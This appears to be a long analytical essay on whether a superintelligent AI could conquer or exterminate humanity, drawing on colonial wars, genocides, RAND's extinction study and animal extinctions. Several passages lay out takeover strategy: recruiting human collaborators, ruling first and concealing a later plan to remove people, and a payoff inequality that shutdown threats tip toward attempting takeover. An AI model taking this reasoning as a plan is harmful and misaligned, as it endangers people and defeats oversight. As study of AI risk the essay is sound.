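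The war had not been settled as of December 4. Talks had stalled, and both sides were still carrying out strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran was insisting on seven "non-negotiable" conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels. It had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait, at considerable expense. President Trump argued that the blockade was choking Iran's economy so effectively that he didn't need a deal or a return to full-scale war.

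Some Iranian hardliners believe they have already won. Salem (2026), in *Iran's hardliners see a weakened Trump*, describes how they used the president's losses in the November midterm elections to demand better terms for peace. This fits Mack's argument that weaker sides win by outlasting the stronger side's political will to fight. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* (2026) argues instead that Iran is losing in the long run and that the allies should focus on keeping it weaker than it was in 2023. But it also calls a final victory "unattainable".

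The opening strikes killed much of Iran's leadership, but the government was still in place nine months later. It could still fall, and nine months is a short time to judge by. The war is also not a test of occupation, because the attackers never tried to hold the country. Occupying Iran, which has roughly 90 million people, would take 1.8 million troops at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, more than everyone on active duty in the American armed forces.

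The war does show that finding targets quickly was not the main obstacle to a political result. Replacing a government takes organized, armed people willing to take over, and a divided opposition could not provide them. The information used for targeting also had gaps. According to Newsweek, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

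This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because Maven sped up one part of the war while humans chose the aims and overall strategy. A system much better than people at politics might have told them in February that killing Khamenei would not be enough. It might also have found a way to make it enough, but nobody can say how.

### What greater intelligence could change

Poor local knowledge looks like the easiest obstacle for an AI to overcome. During the Second World War, the United States set up schools to teach future occupation officials the language, history and culture of Germany and Japan, but some of them later complained that their training was inadequate. A superintelligence would already know every major language and could read a country's official records and intercepted messages. It could work out who was related to whom far more easily than an American lieutenant in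 Iraq could. People could avoid phones and computers, as some insurgents do, but that would make it harder for them to organize.

The shortage of loyal personnel is partly a problem of intelligence and partly one of industry. Situational Awareness imagines a dictator with millions of robot police, programmed to be perfectly obedient, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner thinks this could end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. Such robots would remove several of the obstacles at once, since they would need no leave and have no families pressing for their return. But someone would have to build them, and controlling 8 billion people would take 160 million robots or recruits at 20 per 1,000 people, or 50 million at the ratio the Americans used in Japan.

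Until it had enough robots, an AI would need human collaborators. British rule in India shows that a few outsiders can govern a large population if enough local people work for them. An AI could talk to millions of possible recruits individually, learn what each one wanted and pay them. It might also be better than any colonial governor at keeping local elites divided. But the recruits would have their own aims, and however well the AI managed them, it would still need some of them to run the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

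A short attention span is mostly a trait of human governments. An AI without voters could keep the same administrator, or a copy of it, in a district for 30 years, so it would be much harder to outlast than the United States was in Vietnam or Afghanistan. It might still give up control if keeping it took more resources than it was worth, or if it had to fight another AI at the same time.

Consent is harder to classify. Edelstein thinks people judge an occupier less by abstract legitimacy than by whether it makes them safer and improves their lives. A superintelligence could offer a great deal, including cures for diseases and protection from a rival AI. That protection might win people over, as American protection from the Soviet Union did in Berlin. The superintelligence might also be very persuasive. But many people would object to being ruled by a machine however well it treated them,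 and a small minority could do a lot of damage to power lines and data centers.

Greater intelligence may even make a superintelligence's promises less credible to humans, unless it finds some way to prove its intentions. In Edelstein's study, none of the 12 occupiers that failed to make a credible promise to leave fully succeeded. A promise is credible when breaking it would hurt the side that made it, or when the other side can check that it is being kept. Humans would have few ways to punish a superintelligence that broke its word, and they would know that it could deceive them in ways they might not detect.

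These difficulties matter only to a victor that needs the population alive and working, which a victor waging a war of extermination does not. An AI would be most exposed to them while it still relied on people to mine its metals and repair its power grid. If it could automate that work, it would no longer need their cooperation, and we could learn much less about humanity's chances from the history of occupations.

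## When the stronger side did not need the population

Occupations are difficult mainly because the occupier needs something from the people it governs. An AI might need nothing from people and simply want them out of the way. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* comes close to this objection when it compares superintelligence to the British settlers of Australia, who wanted the land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible.

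An army that means to expel or kill a whole population, unlike one that means to rule it, doesn't have to tell insurgents from everyone else. It can also destroy the food and water that fighters share with their families, and afterwards nobody is left for a new insurgency to recruit.

### The Black War in Tasmania

The British founded a penal colony in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. The island had perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 Aboriginal inhabitants, though historians dispute the number. Between 1815 and 1830 the colonial population grew from 2,000 to 24,000. By 1830 the colony had 680,000 sheep, which grazed largely on Aboriginal hunting grounds. Convicts did most of the farm work, so the settlers had little use for Aboriginal labor.

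The war in the east of the island lasted from 1824 to 1831. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements, 2013) describes hundreds of ambushes, in which colonists attacked camps by night and Aboriginal fighters attacked huts by day. The Aboriginal fighters had spears, stones and clubs, and they learned that a musket took about 30 seconds to reload, so they often drew the colonists' fire and then closed in. Right Now's *Reconciliation in Tasmania* counts 219 colonists killed, which is an annual death rate two and a half times that of Australians in the Second World War.

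In October 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent 2,200 men across the settled districts in a line more than 300 kilometers long, to drive the remaining Aboriginal bands onto a peninsula. In seven weeks the men killed two people and captured two. The colonists believed that at least 500 hostile Aboriginal people were still in the area, but there were probably about 100.

Persuasion ended the war. George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had authorized to negotiate, traveled the island with a party of Aboriginal negotiators. On December 31, 1831, they persuaded 26 hungry and exhausted people, the remnant of two of the main hostile groups, to surrender. The government moved most of the island's survivors to Flinders Island, where disease and a low birth rate reduced about 220 people to 46 by 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby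 islands.

Clements estimates that colonists killed about 600 of the roughly 1,000 Aboriginal people in the east, but thinks the figure could be anywhere from 400 to 1,000. The records contain only 260 killings. Lyndall Ryan, another historian, puts the total at 878. The University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) describes a bitter argument over the ratio of deaths on the two sides. Ryan estimated that four Aboriginal people died for every colonist, while Keith Windschuttle claimed that two colonists died for every Aboriginal person.

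Even the lowest of the other figures implies an unusually destructive war. So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* calculates that the 260 recorded killings alone come to about 6 percent of the eastern Aboriginal population a year, 11 times the average for wars between stateless societies. With 600 killings, the rate is about 14 percent a year. Some historians call this genocide, and others argue that the colonial government did not intend to destroy the Aboriginal population.

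### The Dzungars

The Dzungars were a confederation of Mongol peoples who controlled a large part of Central Asia. They made their own gunpowder weapons and had fought China's Qing dynasty on and off since the 1680s, so the technological gap was much narrower than in Tasmania.

The Qing conquered the Dzungars in 1755 with about 54,000 soldiers. Only 9,000 of these were Manchus, the dynasty's own people, and 2,000 were Dzungars. The Qianlong Emperor at first planned to rule the Dzungars through four khans. Amursana, a Dzungar leader who had helped the Qing and wanted to lead the whole nation, rebelled the same year. The emperor then decided that "our previous military campaigns were too lenient" and ordered his generals to destroy the Dzungars as a people.

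The Qianlong Emperor punished commanders who occupied Dzungar land but let its inhabitants escape. Soldiers massacred the young men and gave women, children and old people to Manchus and loyal Mongols as slaves or servants. The Qing also withheld food from the starving, and Kazakh raiders killed or enslaved many others. Organized resistance was over by 1758.

Common estimates are that 420,000 to 480,000 Dzungars died, or 70 to 80 percent of about 600,000 people, and some estimates are as high as 800,000. The Qing scholar Wei Yuan wrote decades later that smallpox killed 40 percent of Dzungar households, Qing soldiers killed 30 percent, and another 20 percent fled. If Wei was right, disease killed more people than the army did, though war and hunger probably made the epidemic worse.

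The Qing ruled the population instead of removing it just to the south, in the Muslim oasis towns of the Tarim Basin. They told the townspeople that they wanted to kill only Dzungars, and afterwards governed the towns through local Muslim officials. The towns revolted repeatedly over the next hundred years. In Dzungaria, the Qing settled farmers from elsewhere on the emptied land. Of these cases, the two regions come closest to a controlled comparison between ruling a population and removing it, because the empire, the decade and much of the army were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the towns' rebels had exiled leaders across the border who kept coming back.

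### The Herero and Nama

Germany claimed what is now Namibia in 1884. Theodor Leutwein, governor from 1894, wanted to turn the cattle-herding Herero into a labor force for German settlers. He avoided large wars because conquest would have cost more than the German government would pay. The Herero rebelled on January 12, 1904, when the colony had only 770 German soldiers. They killed between 123 and 160 Germans, mostly farmers and traders, and then defeated Leutwein's troops several times.

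The government replaced Leutwein as commander with General Lothar von Trotha, who refused to accept a surrender. The Herero chief, Samuel Maharero, had gathered about 60,000 people and their cattle at the Waterberg plateau, where most of them still hoped for a negotiated peace. On August 11, Trotha attacked with about 1,500 soldiers, 30 artillery pieces and 14 machine guns. Most of the Herero escaped into the Omaheke Desert. German troops massacred many of those they caught and kept others from water, and around 40,000 people died in the desert.

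In October, Trotha announced that his troops would shoot every Herero within the colony's borders. The Kaiser withdrew the order in December, partly because the head of the general staff doubted that Trotha could carry it out. The Germans instead put the survivors in concentration camps and forced them to build railways and roads. About half of the prisoners died.

The Nama, who lived further south, had sent men to fight for the Germans at Waterberg. Most of them changed sides after hearing how the Germans had treated the Herero. At the height of the war, about 2,000 Nama fighters tied down 14,000 German soldiers, partly because they could take refuge in neighboring British territory. Their last major leader held out until 1908, when he accepted payment to go into exile.

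Historians estimate that 40,000 to 80,000 Herero died, about 80 percent of their population, and 10,000 Nama, about half of theirs. The Herero range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many Herero there were before the war.

### How much difference the aim made

| People | Population before the war | Deaths | Length of organized resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal people of eastern Tasmania | About 1,000 | 400 to 1,000 killed | About 8 years |
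| Dzungars | About 600,000 | 420,000 to 480,000; some estimates higher | About 3 years, after 70 years of earlier wars |
| Herero | 50,000 to 100,000 | 40,000 to 80,000 | About 7 months |
| Nama | About 20,000 | About 10,000 | More than 3 years |

Much weaker groups have often resisted for a long time when the stronger side wanted labor, taxes or a legitimate government. The Taliban outlasted a 20-year American effort. The Herero and the Dzungars collapsed much faster once their enemies stopped trying to govern them.

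Wars were not always shorter when the stronger side wanted the population gone. About a thousand people in Tasmania kept fighting for about as long as the United States occupied Iraq, while the Zulu kingdom fell in less than six months to an enemy that had no plan to remove the Zulus. The clearer difference is what happened afterwards. Resistance to an occupier can start again when the occupier weakens or a new generation grows up, but the Dzungars and the Aboriginal people of eastern Tasmania were never able to fight another war.

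In all of these wars, the stronger side first considered some form of rule or coexistence. The Qing planned to install four khans, Leutwein wanted workers, and Arthur proposed a reserve in northeast Tasmania. In each case, policy became harsher after the weaker side fought back. This makes the difficulty of occupation less reassuring, because making a population hard to govern can also give the stronger side a reason to get rid of it.

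The stronger side's aim is only one possible reason for these collapses. The most obvious alternative is that the populations were small. Eastern Tasmania's Aboriginal population fell from about 1,000 to about 100 in eight years, or about 25 percent a year. That rate means 250 deaths or removals in the first year, which a few dozen armed parties could bring about, but it would mean 2 billion in a population of 8 billion.

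Disease caused a large share of the deaths in Dzungaria and on Flinders Island, as it had in Mexico and Peru. The victims were also weak or divided before the final campaigns began. The Dzungars had been through decades of war and had lost many people to Kazakh raids. A cattle plague in the 1890s had killed most of the Herero's herds and left many people hungry or in debt. Aboriginal bands in Tasmania fought each other as well as the colonists.

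These cases are also famous because they ended in destruction, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts at removal succeed. Trotha's campaign against the Nama in the same war partly failed. He threatened them with extermination too, but also offered terms to those who surrendered. The government recalled him in late 1905 because he had not subdued the Nama.

Removing a population took local help, just as ruling one does. Aboriginal guides went with the colonial patrols, and Uyghurs supplied the Qing army. The Germans armed Herero "peace patrols" to persuade people still in hiding to surrender, with false promises of food and decent treatment. When the Germans no longer needed the patrollers, they put them in the camps. An AI trying to remove humanity might also recruit people, and its recruits would have even more reason to ask what would happen to them afterwards.

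Governments at home also restrained their commanders somewhat. The British colonial secretary warned Arthur that trying to make the Aboriginal people extinct would leave "an indelible stain" on the government. German churches and socialists protested against Trotha's war. An AI might have no public to answer to, so these cases may be too reassuring in that respect.

### An AI that still needs workers

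Many German colonists turned against the war on the Herero because it was destroying the cattle and labor they wanted. Afterwards, the colony banned the Herero from owning land or cattle and dispersed them among settlers' farms as forced labor. By contrast, the colonists in Tasmania had convicts to do their work, and the Qing could bring in farmers from elsewhere. A stronger side that can replace a population's labor loses one of its main reasons to spare that population.

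An AI would at first need people much more than the colonists in Tasmania needed the Aboriginal Tasmanians, because millions of workers run the power plants, chip factories and mines it would depend on. If it killed them before it had enough robots to replace them, which might take years, it would shut down too. This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI would exterminate people immediately, but its dependence would protect them only until the robots were ready. It would also protect these workers better than the rest of humanity, who are the majority.

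An AI could therefore rule people first and remove them later. The history of occupation would be relevant to the first stage, and humanity's best chance might be to resist then. But a patient AI would have good reason to make that stage comfortable and to hide its plan to remove people.

Today's population also has nuclear weapons, which none of these peoples had. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. The Herero could not threaten Berlin, but a nuclear-armed state could destroy data centers and power plants, which might deter an AI that still depended on them. The threat would be weaker if those sites were near the state's own cities, or if the AI could interfere with the weapons or the people who controlled them.

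### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this.

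The team chose this method because they doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, and came to a different conclusion about each:

- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for it to cause extinction, though it would be catastrophic.
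- **Pathogens:** they could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out.
- **Climate:** they concluded that deliberate heating could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what part AI would play in bringing this about.

The difficulty in every scenario is reaching the last survivors. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species* also argues that dispersal makes people hard to wipe out, and adds that a catastrophe would have to overcome their ability to learn about the threat and respond to it. It still concludes that some possible catastrophes are large enough to do so.

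RAND's team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

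RAND's study is about whether everyone could be killed, which is a narrower question than whether humanity could fight a superintelligence. Some Dzungars, Herero and Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, so their enemies failed by RAND's standard, but these peoples had lost their land and their power to resist.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control with few deaths and cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the attack killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of its roughly 9 million inhabitants.

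The distinction between taking control and causing extinction is right, but Rotterdam is a favorable example because the Dutch army had already been fighting for several days and most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation. In Namibia, fewer Herero surrendered after they heard how the Germans treated prisoners. An AI that wanted a quick surrender before exterminating people would have to keep the extermination plan secret.

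### Whether taking over would be worth it

All of this assumes that an AI would have a reason to take over, and Grace doubts that many goals would give it one. Taking over the world would help with almost any goal if it took no effort or resources, but it takes so much of both that for most human goals it isn't worth considering. It would probably be easier for an AI than for a person, but Grace asks whether it would be easy enough to be the best way to pursue most goals.

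It also matters how far into the future an AI cares about results. Grace gives the example of a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game before the clock runs out. Gathering resources to become a better player would only waste time. Many useful systems might also never search for every possible way to reach their goals. An AI that ran Walmart could plan and forecast like a good manager without looking for ways to control everybody.

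A simple calculation shows which goals would make a takeover worthwhile. Let complete success at the AI's goal be worth 1, and let *s* be what it can expect to achieve without taking over. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if

$$p - c > s$$

An AI that can get 95 percent of what it wants by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if *p* − *c* is above 0.95, where *p* is its chance of success and *c* is the share of what it wants that it would lose in the attempt. An AI that wants most of the Earth's energy for itself might get only a thousandth of it by cooperating. For that AI, even a 2 percent chance of success would justify an attempt if *c* were 0.01.

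Grace's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems with modest or short-term goals. It weakens as AI becomes more capable, because that would raise *p* and lower *c*. It also weakens if people threaten to shut an AI down, because *s* might then fall close to zero even for a system with modest goals. Germany's calculation changed in a similar way when the Herero rebelled in 1904. Its government had not been willing to pay for a full conquest of the Herero, but it sent thousands of soldiers after the rebellion began.

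## Humans and other species

The Herero and the Dzungars were as intelligent as the people who destroyed them. Cognitive gaps that are plainly large exist only between humans and other animals. The usual example is the chimpanzee, and people who fear superintelligence often say that AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees. Perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees are left in the wild, and their survival depends mainly on how much forest people clear and how much they hunt. Nobody declared war on them, but farmers wanted land and hunters wanted meat, and the chimpanzees could not organize against either.

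### The loss of the large mammals

Many other species declined as humans spread. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species include giant ground sloths and most of the elephants' relatives. Saber-toothed cats and several other large predators also died out.

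Climate change is the rival explanation for the extinctions, since the last ice age ended during the same period, but the geographic pattern counts against it. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* compares South America with sub-Saharan Africa, where the climate changed about as much. South America lost a very large share of its big mammals and Africa lost few. African animals had evolved alongside early humans, while the South American ones had never met a human hunter. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* disagrees, linking the North American losses to climate. But a few hunters may be enough to wipe out animals that breed slowly, so human population growth could be a poor measure of hunting.

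These extinctions could be very slow. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. In that time, a population of a million would die out if deaths exceeded births by only 0.1 percent of the population a year. Hunters would not have noticed such a slow decline and need not have intended it. The extinctions are good evidence that a much cleverer species can wipe out others as a side effect, but they are less useful as evidence about a war in which the weaker side knows it is under attack.

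Larger brains may have helped the animals survive too. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that surviving species have brains 53 percent larger, on average, than extinct ones, after allowing for body size. Brainier animals may have learned to avoid hunters or coped better with a changing climate.

### Clever animals that do not rule

If greater intelligence reliably brought control, we should see the effect between other species as well. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that human dominance over chimpanzees is a sample of one, and that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards. Leopards may have caused almost 40 percent of adult deaths in some chimpanzee populations, according to a study cited in *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* (Corredor-Ospina, Kreyer and colleagues, 2021). Chimpanzees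 do sometimes mob a leopard and take its prey. In July 2020, a group of bonobos, their close relatives, kept a young leopard up a tree in the Congo for about two hours, screaming at it and shaking branches, then left to eat without either side having touched the other.

Chimpanzees have had more success against gorillas, which are much stronger and probably about as clever. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* reports that groups of chimpanzees in Gabon attacked gorillas twice and killed an infant each time. The chimpanzees' advantage was in numbers and cooperation.

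Katja Grace makes a similar objection at AI Impacts, writing that elephants have not "in any sense won over gnats". This example is weaker than the leopard, because elephants and gnats want different things and hardly compete. But both examples suggest that a moderate lead in intelligence gives an animal little power over its neighbors. The forum post concludes that humans differ from other animals in kind, and that the species on our side of that divide wins. If so, the relation between intelligence and power looks like the threshold curve described earlier, nearly flat among other animals and then very steep. The post leaves open whether there is another such divide above us.

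### Emus, rats and smallpox

Humans often fail to control much simpler animals. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking understands far more than the cat but can't talk it into the carrier, and Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server would have the same trouble with us. But most cats do get to the vet, because their owners can pick them up or ask someone else to, and an AI can also find people to act for it.

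Cegłowski's "argument from emus" is about what groups of humans can do. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered, and Cegłowski says they won.

In 1932, emus in Australia defeated an army force of three men, not the country as a whole. Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers had two machine guns and 10,000 rounds against about 20,000 birds. On November 4 they let more than 1,000 emus come close before firing, but the gun jammed after they had killed 12. They also mounted a gun on a truck, which could not catch the birds and shook too much for the gunner to fire. Afterwards the government refused to send the army again and relied on bounties and fences. Hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, about 58 times Meredith's confirmed kills. Tasmania's emus had died out by the 1860s without any military campaign.

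Other campaigns against animals and diseases had very different results:

| Target | Time | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emus in Western Australia | Five weeks in 1932 | Three soldiers and 9,860 rounds | 986 confirmed dead |
| Malaria worldwide | 1955–1969 | Insecticide and drugs in dozens of countries | Gone from some regions, but the global goal was abandoned |
| Smallpox worldwide | 1967–1977 | Vaccination, at a cost of about $300 million | Eradicated |
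| Rats on South Georgia | 2011–2018 | Over 300 tonnes of poisoned bait, at a cost of about £10 million | Eradicated |

Effort explains part of the difference. On South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped bait everywhere a rat might live, and teams later spent months checking for survivors. No city has made a comparable effort. The Canadian province of Alberta has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s by patrolling its border and killing any that get in.

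Breeding rate matters too. Suppose a population left alone multiplies by a factor of *R* each year, and people kill a fraction *k* of it each year before it breeds. The population shrinks only if *R*(1 − *k*) is below 1, which means

$$k > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Elephants can increase by at most about 7 percent a year, so killing a little over 6.5 percent of them each year eventually wipes them out. If rats increase tenfold in a year, people have to kill more than 90 percent of them every year, or all of them at once. This difference fits the pattern of the prehistoric extinctions, in which Svenning and colleagues found very few losses among mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms. It also helps explain why Grace's gnats are safe. Fast breeding also lets a species adapt without any thought. The few mosquitoes that could survive insecticide had offspring that could too, which is one reason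 the malaria campaign failed.

By this measure, humans resemble elephants. Few human populations have ever grown by more than 4 percent a year, so an enemy that killed slightly under 4 percent of us each year could cancel out even that growth. We could not evolve resistance to a new weapon within a single war, so we would have to defend ourselves by understanding the threat and working together, which no elephant or mosquito can do on a human scale.

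Knowledge can help an attacker overcome a target's fast breeding. The screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living cattle, can lay hundreds of eggs. American scientists learned that females usually mate only once, so they released huge numbers of males sterilized with radiation. They had cleared the United States of the fly by 1982, though it has since spread north again through Central America and Mexico. The method used on South Georgia relied partly on the rats' limited understanding. The poison took days to kill, so the rats did not connect it with the bait and kept eating. A superintelligence might likewise be able to attack us in ways whose effects appear too late for us to trace their cause.

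Smallpox shows that the cognitive gap may matter little on its own. A virus has no mind, and human brains did not change between 1700 and 1977, so the gap was equally wide in both years. In 1700 smallpox killed people across much of the world, and they had only crude and risky defenses. By 1977 their knowledge and organization had improved: they had a safe and stable vaccine, a system for finding cases, and governments willing to cooperate. The virus also had no animal host in which it could survive.

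### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human dominance in much the same way. Humans copy useful methods from each other, improve them slightly and pass them on, so a society comes to know things that no member could have worked out alone. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he argues that natural selection directly favored our capacity for culture, rather than it being just a by-product of intelligence, and that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Our long childhoods, for example, give us time to learn what earlier generations discovered.

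Chimpanzees learn from each other too, but their discoveries hardly accumulate. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, writes that using twigs to get termites out of mounds was the peak of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago and still is today. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in the same period. Grace's Stone Age genius is weak because few discoveries had accumulated by then. Grace thinks that humans without their culture are "much like other animals", and that human-level intelligence alone would get an AI almost nothing.

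A 2007 experiment by the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues supports part of this. They gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity, and cause and effect, but the children were far better at learning from others. Children of that age have had little schooling, so the difference probably has a biological basis. But we can't tell from two-year-olds how adult humans would compare with adult chimpanzees if neither had any culture.

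A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes a stronger version of the cultural explanation from David Chapman's book *Better without AI*. Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. That date looks too late, because people with spears and fire had helped wipe out most of the largest land animals long before anyone farmed, and chimpanzees have never done anything comparable. But spears and fire are also culture, so the extinctions count against Chapman's dates more than against the cultural explanation.

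Intelligence and culture are hard to separate as sources of human power, which required both a brain that can absorb culture and a large store of culture to absorb. A person raised without any culture would have very little power. Chimpanzees that researchers raised in human homes learned some signs and household habits but never learned to read a book or add to what was in it. Over the last ten thousand years only the store of culture has changed much, which is why culture explains the recent growth in human power so well.

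### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues against comparing humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans. He says two steps separate us from chimpanzees: we acquired symbolic language, and we began to build on our ancestors' technology. Both were steps from nothing to something, so nobody can repeat them. An AI could improve on our physics, but that would be a smaller change than going from no physics to physics. Vinding adds that we can understand a good deal about any future intelligence through economics, game theory and physical law, while a chimpanzee has no general ideas about humans.

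This is a good reason not to assume that the gap between AI and humans will resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But the gap could still be too large for us to win a war. The Herero had language and technology, and so did the Germans who destroyed them. General knowledge about an opponent is also of limited use. We know that a superintelligence would need electricity and could not send signals faster than light, but a commander could not work out from this where it was going to attack.

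There may also be other steps that can happen only once. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and when experts die, most of what they never taught or wrote down is lost. Another commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Humans have never been able to copy a trained mind. Copying could greatly speed up the accumulation of culture, though nobody knows whether it would matter as much as language did.

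Vinding also warns against confusing cognitive power with the ability to achieve goals in general, which depends heavily on tools and culture. He argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that human ingenuity is only one part of the large system that produces new technology. Elsewhere he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and many of their machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the highest efficiency physics allows. This limits how quickly greater intelligence could make an economy grow, but it limits military power less because some weapons need little energy. The vaccine that ended smallpox used hardly any energy, and an engineered pathogen would not need much either.

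### Power, technology and tree shrews

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence on which AI passes mice, chimpanzees and then people. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that we should ask instead about power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans are powerful because of their technology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but in terms of power they are already "superintelligent" by comparison.

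Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will be another technology that adds to human power. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them, though they grant that machines are far ahead where speed decides the outcome, as in chess. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can use measures such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdowns to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

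Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that power comes from technology and not intelligence seems right as history. But it doesn't follow that intelligence matters little, because someone had to think of the technology. In the past, technology could advance while brains stayed the same because it accumulated over many generations. If AI systems could do the same work much faster, an advantage in intelligence would turn into one in technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress also depends on experiments and on the slow adjustment of organizations, which faster thinking would not speed up much. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and this reply is more convincing for hospitals than for war, where a side may accept risks that no regulator would.

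The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, answers the complaint about definitions in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that intelligence is unclear at the margins, so there is no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, a small squirrel-like mammal, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. The group expects AI to become so much smarter than people that the unclear cases stop mattering.

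A 2017 paper jokingly "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size, like intelligence, is not well defined. A snake, for example, can be 40 feet long and only six inches wide. We can still say confidently that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea. It also allows for uneven abilities. Mozart was far more intelligent than a tree shrew, but he probably could not have caught one with his bare hands. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems may sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures alone would not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

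But the tree shrew example leaves open whether a much smarter mind would also be much more powerful. Mozart was far smarter than any tree shrew, yet he had almost no effect on them. Alone in a forest in Borneo, he would have been in more danger than the tree shrews were. The people who now threaten some tree shrews by clearing that forest have chainsaws, roads and a market for timber. A much smarter mind would need some way to acquire such things to become much more powerful.

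### Back to the colonial wars

If culture explains human power, colonial wars become more relevant to AI, because European empires and the peoples they attacked were often very far apart in accumulated knowledge, tools and organization. In the narrow-range argument, these wars have little relevance because the two sides had similar minds.

Energy use is a crude measure of how much human societies can differ. A chimpanzee uses only the energy in its food. People today use about 600 quintillion joules a year, or roughly 2,300 watts each, which is more than 20 times what a human body needs. A forager with a fire might use two to five times as much energy as the body alone. By this measure, most of the gap between chimpanzees and us opened up after our ancestors became foragers. Energy use is not the same as fighting strength, however, because nineteenth-century soldiers took only a little of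 their country's coal to the battlefield.

People who argue that AI is less dangerous because culture explains human dominance therefore have to take the colonial record seriously, in Tasmania as well as Ethiopia.

If people who fear AI explain our power over chimpanzees by culture, they can't also use that power as direct evidence of what a better brain would do. A cultural gap can also narrow through learning in a way that a gap between brains can't. The Mapuche learned to breed and ride horses within a few decades, but no chimpanzee has learned to make a rifle. Whether people could catch up with a superintelligence in the same way depends on how much of its lead consists of things they could learn.

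### What an AI could learn by reading

An AI does not have to start in the Stone Age, because it can begin with much of what humanity has written down. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace's genius is therefore a poor comparison for such a system, though a good one for an AI with no access to human knowledge. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that anyone could have gotten much out of a language model in 1950, even with enough computing power, because there was no internet to train it on.

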